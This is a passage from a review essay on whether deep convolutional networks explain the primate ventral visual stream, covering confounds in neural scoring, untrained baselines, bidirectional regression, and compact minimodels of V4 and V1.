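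Her argument covers less of the vision debate than its title suggests. Her cases are networks fitted directly to neural recordings, which are used to find a function and whose units nobody claims resemble neurons. She sets aside work from DiCarlo's lab that uses a network to represent the ventral visual stream itself, though she says the trade-off applies to some of that lab's work. This exclusion matters because one of her main complaints is that the networks don't explain why neurons compute one function and not another. That is fair for networks fitted to recordings, but task-optimized networks do provide a possible explanation of the kind she asks for, which is that the function helps with the task, though this may be wrong or too vague.

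Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models are often harder to understand, but deny that this makes the brain harder to understand. Scientists use the model as a means to understand vision. In their toy example, five factors determine some behavior. Bob's model has only two predictors, which he adds up in his head without ever making a mistake, but he predicts the behavior badly. Alice's model has five predictors that approximate the real factors. She muddles the weights and always forgets the fifth predictor, but still predicts the behavior better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behavior better, although Bob understands his model better than she understands hers.

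The example assumes that Alice's predictors correspond to the real factors, but the two sides disagree about whether a deep network's features correspond to anything in the brain. If Alice's five predictors worked but had nothing to do with the causes, it would be much less obvious that she understood more than Bob. The example also measures understanding by prediction alone, which Chirimuuta would not accept. Crook and Kästner's fuller account adds the ability to answer questions about a phenomenon and to intervene on it, and they say that whether complex models deepen understanding in practice is an empirical matter.

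Their better evidence comes from research into how networks work internally. A team including Chris Olah studied how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. The team found that more than 50,000 parameters implement an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences, and they rebuilt that part of the network by hand. Crook and Kästner propose doing the same with networks trained on tasks that animals face, then testing the findings in real brains. Willeke and colleagues have made a start. They found groups of V4 neurons that prefer eye-like shapes, fur patterns, grids or curves, noticed that units in InceptionV1 have very similar preferences, and suggested using the network to predict how V4 encodes color boundaries.

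If researchers could divide most of a network into parts as easy to understand as the curve detectors, Chirimuuta's trade-off would be much weaker. Crook and Kästner admit that this division is the least certain step in their plan. Curves are also a favorable case, because researchers already knew what a curve detector should do.

Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, raises a different problem for Chirimuuta. If the true explanation of vision is complicated, a preference for simple models will lead scientists away from it. People can also feel they understand something when they don't, and they may understand a theory that is false. Chirimuuta can reply that an explanation nobody can follow isn't much use. Thompson agrees that intelligibility matters, but would treat it as only one, loose constraint on the search for explanations,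 because what scientists find intelligible changes as they get used to new tools.

### What a network must share with the visual system

Some of this disagreement is about what people want from an explanation. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, a group of philosophers and neuroscientists, don't answer the title question because they think it is too broad. Deep networks may satisfy someone who wants insight into how recognition could work, but they won't satisfy someone who wants an accurate account of the visual system's causes. A network might also explain how people categorize objects but nothing about color vision.

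For mechanistic explanation, their most useful point is that a model has to be accurate only about the features a modeler attributes to the brain. Nobody thinks that IT has as many neurons as a network's top layer has units, so a difference in those numbers is no objection to the model. If a modeler claims that the network's sequence of layers corresponds to the sequence of visual areas, but makes no such claim for its one-way connections or for backpropagation, only the sequence has to be right. Even when a model is accurate, using it to explain a mechanism takes an extra step. If a model detects edges by subtracting one blurred copy of an image from another, it doesn't follow that cells in the visual system do the same.

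The rule is fair to modelers, but it may be too lenient. A modeler who attributes very little to the brain avoids most objections but also explains very little. The rule sets no threshold for how much a network must share with the visual system before it explains recognition, and Colaço and colleagues would probably say that no single threshold exists, because every model is partial. Neuroscientists explain the nerve impulse with one model of ion channels, another of voltage across the membrane, and several more, and none of these explains it completely. A network could likewise describe the order of the processing stages, while another model describes what happens at each stage.

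Brain-Score's creators have more to show under this rule, because a mechanistic hypothesis attributes a network's parts to the brain, and those parts have to match in function as well as activity. Colaço and colleagues also separate understanding a network from understanding its relation to the brain. Olah's kind of analysis helps explain the network but not the regression that connects it to the neurons. A researcher could know what every unit in a layer does without knowing why a particular weighted sum of their outputs follows the activity of a cell in IT.

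## Tests of whether good prediction means a shared mechanism

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that a network can predict neurons and behavior well while having little in common with biological vision. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but contains no gears. Their more specific worry about vision concerns the pictures that researchers use for testing.

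### When two cues vary together

Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes for round objects and 2 for square ones, whatever their surface. In the test pictures, every round object happens to be spotted and every square one striped. A network unit outputs 1 for spots and 0 for stripes, and carries no information about shape. Regression finds

predicted spikes = 8z + 2

where z is the unit's output. This is exactly right for every picture, including new ones, as long as the new ones keep the same pairing. Swapping the surfaces separates the two cues:

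| Picture | Neuron's spikes | Unit's output | Predicted spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, spotted | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Square, striped | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Round, striped | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Square, spotted | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The correlation between prediction and response is 1 across the first two rows but 0 across all four. Refitting the regression to all four rows doesn't help, because its best prediction is then 6 spikes every time.

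Texture can predict the neuron's response well even if it doesn't match shape in every picture. If half the objects are round and the two cues agree in nine pictures out of ten, texture alone correlates with the neuron's response at 0.8 and accounts for 64 percent of its variance. The 2014 network explained less than that at a typical IT site. Shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, and networks often rely on texture.

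Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dujmović and colleagues deliberately introduced such a confound. The experimenters took object pictures from an IT data set, added a patch of pixels whose position indicated the category, and trained a network that learned to classify by the patch. They compared the network with macaque IT using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which involves no regression. RSA measures how differently each system responds to each pair of pictures, then correlates the two sets of differences. For some placements of the patches, the network matched IT as well as networks that had trained on ImageNet and then on clean pictures. In follow-up work, unpublished at the time, regression scores also rose sharply when the patches were present.

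Nobody would propose the patch-reading network as a model of vision, so this result counts against the scoring methods. It is less clear how far it undermines the published scores. In a 2014 comparison, a hypothetical observer who knew every category label predicted IT less well than the network did, so a cue that reveals only the category can't explain the whole fit. But if each object has the same surface in every picture, shape and texture are also correlated within a category.

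Language models provide a less contrived case. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tests how well models trained on pictures, text, or both predict visual responses to 1,000 captioned photographs. The results were markedly similar in four people and six macaques. Macaques have no language, so the success of language models in people is weak evidence for the view, held by some researchers, that human visual cortex is itself aligned with language. The models probably succeed because captions and visual responses both depend on what is in the picture, which is a real similarity but far from a shared mechanism.

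The weak point of the confound argument is its assumption that the neurons respond to shape. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from macaque IT during which shape, texture and pose varied independently, and finds a bias toward texture. If that is right, a network that relies on texture may predict IT's responses because IT also favors texture. People's preference for shape would then have to come from how the rest of the brain uses IT's signals.

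### What people do and networks don't

Bowers and colleagues would rather test models with controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property of an image and checks whether people and networks react alike. Brain-Score includes some data from such experiments but averages over the conditions, which hides the effect of each change.

Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. People who see a cat with an elephant's skin call it a cat. One network called it an elephant with 64 percent confidence, and "cat" wasn't among its top three answers. CORnet-S, which its creators described as the current best model of the ventral stream, also relies mostly on texture.

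Different training can make networks use shape more, but they tend to rely on local details of the outline rather than the overall form. Baker and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes and found that roughening the outline, which spoils local detail but keeps the overall form, hurt the networks more than rearranging the parts did. People show the opposite pattern. Malhotra and colleagues gave people and networks new objects that could be classified by either shape or a second cue, such as the color of one segment. People used shape, while the networks used the other cue. This happened even with a 50-layer network that had already been trained to rely on shape and was retrained only in its last layer.

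People are also sensitive to how the parts of an object relate to each other. After learning a figure made of lines, they rarely confuse it with a version in which one line has moved from above its neighbor to below it, but they do confuse it with a version that changes more pixels while keeping the relations between the lines. Networks confused both versions with the original, even after explicit training on the relations.

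These results count against particular networks, most of which were trained on ImageNet and some of which are now old. Networks trained on far more images do better. CLIP, trained on 400 million images, makes errors more like people's than earlier networks did, although Bowers and colleagues still found a large gap. For images reduced to edges, the ten best models on Brain-Score at the time had an error consistency with people of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

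Many of the commentators published alongside the article accepted that current networks fail these tests. Their best objection was to the alternative models. Spratling argued that a model of vision has to be able to process images, and Love and Mok complained about "toy models evaluated against a checklist of laboratory findings". A theory that works only on tidy line drawings may avoid what makes vision hard. Wichmann and colleagues added that the article doesn't rule out that future networks with other designs or training could pass.

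In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny that they ever wanted to abandon deep networks. They had listed improving them as one of four approaches worth pursuing. But they call the ability to recognize photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry". Their example is JIM, a neural network from 1992 that recognizes only simple line drawings but explains why people are sensitive to the relations between an object's parts.

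Bowers and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether JIM can be compared with convolutional networks. JIM can't process photographs, but convolutional networks can process line drawings, so researchers could compare the two on drawings. Spratling's requirement excludes JIM before that comparison takes place. But the commentators are right that explaining a few effects in drawings falls far short of explaining how people recognize a cat in a garden. Both sides want better networks tested against psychological experiments, so the dispute is now hardly about the whole approach.

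### Networks that have learned nothing

If a network's training makes it resemble the brain, the same network with random weights should predict brain responses much less accurately. Farahat (2025) tested this in *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience*, using regression to predict responses from the layers of VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, before and after training on ImageNet. Training raised the median correlation between predicted and actual responses by only 0.009 in macaque V1, but by 0.132 in IT. With human fMRI, the gains were about 0.01 in V1 and 0.14 to 0.18 in two later areas.

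After one pass through the training images, VGG16 predicted V1 worse than it had with random weights, and it recovered only by the end of training. Its predictions of IT mostly kept improving.

A random network can do this well because filtering and pooling still produce many varied features for the regression to use. A good score therefore reflects the architecture and the regression as well as anything the network has learned. Farahat found that architecture mattered a good deal among random networks but much less once training had adjusted all the weights, so comparing only trained networks can hide what the architecture contributes.

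He also filled handwritten digits with ten different textures and had networks identify either the digit or the texture. The best random networks identified textures almost as well as trained ones but were much worse at identifying digits. So a convolutional network can capture a lot of texture information without training, and this may be much of what it needs to predict V1.

Another of Farahat's results is a bigger problem for scoring networks by how well they predict neural activity. He trained small networks directly on V1 recordings, varying the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output. The networks with nonlinear rules all predicted V1 about equally well, but they differed considerably in how closely their units' preferences for edges at particular angles resembled those of real neurons. Networks with more realistic preferences tended to predict better when he included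 the random networks in the comparison, but among the trained networks alone, prediction scores barely varied with this resemblance.

Regression can't fully explain the V1 result, because RSA gives a similar one. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that a small untrained network matched human V1 better than its trained counterpart on large images. The advantage disappeared at the low resolution used in training, and the correlations were tiny, around 0.05. The study found few reliable differences in later areas, but its networks were trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, so it is weak evidence about how training on ImageNet affects the match with IT.

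For IT, Farahat's gap is better evidence that training matters than the modest fMRI differences Saxe and colleagues reported. It supports the argument from optimization in the areas closest to object recognition, where that argument is most plausible. But the gap depends on the network's width. Farahat cites Kazemian and colleagues, who made untrained convolutional networks very wide and found that they predicted higher visual areas about as well as a trained AlexNet. With enough random features, regression can apparently make up for much of the missing training. A reported fit therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an untrained network of the same design and size.

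Even where training helps, the brain may learn differently from a network. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared the error signals of backpropagation with human brain activity and found that neither their order nor their layout matched what a biologically plausible version would produce. They conclude that networks and brains may share the content of their representations but probably learn it by different mechanisms. This is evidence against backpropagation as the brain's learning rule, but not against using it only as a convenient way to find good weights.

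### More accurate networks, worse matches

Linsley and colleagues tested whether models that recognize objects better still fit IT better, as they did in 2014. On Brain-Score's IT data, the fit of the best models improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70 percent, where the models explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above that level, more accurate models fit worse.

Researchers who submit models to Brain-Score often don't say how they trained them, so Linsley and colleagues ran a second comparison, using different recordings and hundreds of networks of known origin from a public library. According to *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), an earlier report on the same problem, two monkeys saw each picture repeatedly, for 200 milliseconds and in a different position each time, so the recordings showed which parts of the picture drove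 a neuron. About 30 percent of the networks (111) recognized objects as accurately as people, and four did better. The networks' fit to the recordings again rose with accuracy and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

In the third comparison, people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognize the object. The researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's answer and compared the two maps. The network that best matched the human maps captured about half the variance in them, and more accurate networks captured much less. Linsley and colleagues suggest that these networks increasingly rely on background textures and other features that people don't use.

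Gokce and colleagues found that the fit levels off as networks grow, rather than falling. The two findings conflict, and a small decline in IT scores is hard to interpret, given how much Huang and colleagues could change one network's score while barely affecting its outputs. But both findings contradict the expectation that better computer vision would keep producing better models of IT. Accuracy and the amount of training data helped explain how well the less accurate networks matched IT, but none of the factors that Linsley and colleagues tested, including size, architecture and training data, helped explain the match among the more accurate ones.

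When they trained networks to recognize objects while keeping the networks' importance maps close to the human ones, the fit to IT improved significantly, and the networks became more human-like in their sensitivity to adversarial images. They don't conclude that deep networks are the wrong kind of model. The finding counts against using whichever network currently tops an engineering contest, and in favor of choosing training goals with biology in mind.

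### Predicting the network from the brain

All of these scores measure how well a network predicts neurons. A study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* also ran the regression in reverse, using recorded neurons to predict the networks' units. Its senior author is Kohitij Kar, one of the three researchers who used a network to control V4 neurons in 2019. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the team used 1,320 natural or realistic pictures of ten kinds of object, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other variations. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' units. Predictions between two monkeys showed no such imbalance. The units that matched the brain were also better at predicting human behavior.

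One-way regression from a network's units to brain activity can't reveal features that the network has and the brain lacks. It fits a useful combination of units and gives the rest weights near zero, so the network can have any number of these extra features without lowering its score.

Neurons might also predict a network's units poorly because too few neurons were recorded. A network layer may have many thousands of units, while an experimenter records from a few hundred sites at most, which can't capture everything in IT. A unit might have a counterpart among the unrecorded neurons. The comparison between monkeys helps address this only if the same neurons predict another monkey's neurons much better than they predict the network's units. Equally accurate prediction in both directions between monkeys would be unsurprising, since both contribute similar numbers of sites.

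Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that training can change the imbalance. They trained a network on unlabeled images with an extra penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. The share of variance in the network's units that 168 IT sites could explain rose from 12 to 29 percent. A combined score, the harmonic mean of the results in the two directions, rose from about 20 to 31 percent. They describe the loss in the usual direction, predicting IT activity from the network, as modest, but solving the harmonic mean for the missing number suggests a fall from very roughly 60 percent to 33.

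Dimensionality may therefore explain part of the imbalance. Bowers and colleagues cite Elmoznino and Bonner, who found that networks whose activity spreads over more dimensions predict visual cortex better, even after allowing for size, depth and training. More varied features make it easier for the regression to predict neurons from the network, but harder to predict the network from neurons. A high reverse score can also mislead, because a network with very few distinct features would be easy to predict but useless as a model.

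*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a better standard for the mapping, which allows only the kinds of mapping that work between one animal's brain and another's and applies them in both directions. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sets a similar goal, that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's.

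The reverse test counts mainly against one-way scoring and against the claim that a whole network layer corresponds to IT. Under the rule Colaço and colleagues propose, a modeler who claims that only some of a layer's units correspond to the brain can disregard the rest. But the modeler then has to say which units correspond, and the reverse test is one way to identify them.

Most of these comparisons also reduce a neuron's response to one number per picture, recorded while the animal passively views it. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares 38 networks with two monkeys viewing the same 1,320 pictures passively or during a discrimination task, and reports a poorer match when the task makes more demands. A neuron's tuning can also change during a response. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes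 cells in macaque face patches that first respond to any object, then quickly switch to faces alone. Units in a standard one-way network keep the same tuning throughout, but networks with feedback could in principle change theirs, so this problem does not apply to deep networks in general.

### Models small enough to examine

The tests so far measure how well a finished network matches the brain. Benjamin Cowley, Patricia Stan, Jonathan Pillow and Matthew Smith instead looked for networks simple enough to study. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, which Neuroscience News covers in *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, they object that the most predictive models have millions of parameters, which make their computations hard to understand. They first built a model that predicted macaque V4 neurons very well, alternating between recording new responses and retraining the model on them. They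 then searched for compact networks that still predicted the neurons well.

*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) describes small two-layer networks fitted to recordings from six mice and two monkeys. Cutting the first layer to 16 filters reduced accuracy only a little, while shrinking the second layer reduced it a lot, so the final design has 16 filters followed by 320. The first 16 are simple enough that people can see what they detect by looking at them. Some respond to striped patches at a particular angle, and others to a spot that differs from its surroundings. The results were similar in both species.

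Small models like these weaken Chirimuuta's claim that accurately predicting neurons' responses requires functions too complicated for people to understand. They also come closer to meeting the standard Humphries takes from Deutsch, because a researcher can remove one of 16 filters and see which predictions fail.

Compact models are evidence for deep networks as a tool, and against the assumption that the networks have to be enormous. But the confound remains, because a small network fitted to pictures in which shape and texture go together can use texture just as a large one can, though its reliance on texture should be much easier to spot. Chirimuuta's complaint that networks fitted directly to recordings leave the "why" unexplained also still applies. A compact model does give experimenters a specific proposal about the steps between picture and response. They can test it by designing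 pictures that separate the steps, or by silencing the cells that are supposed to carry out one of them.
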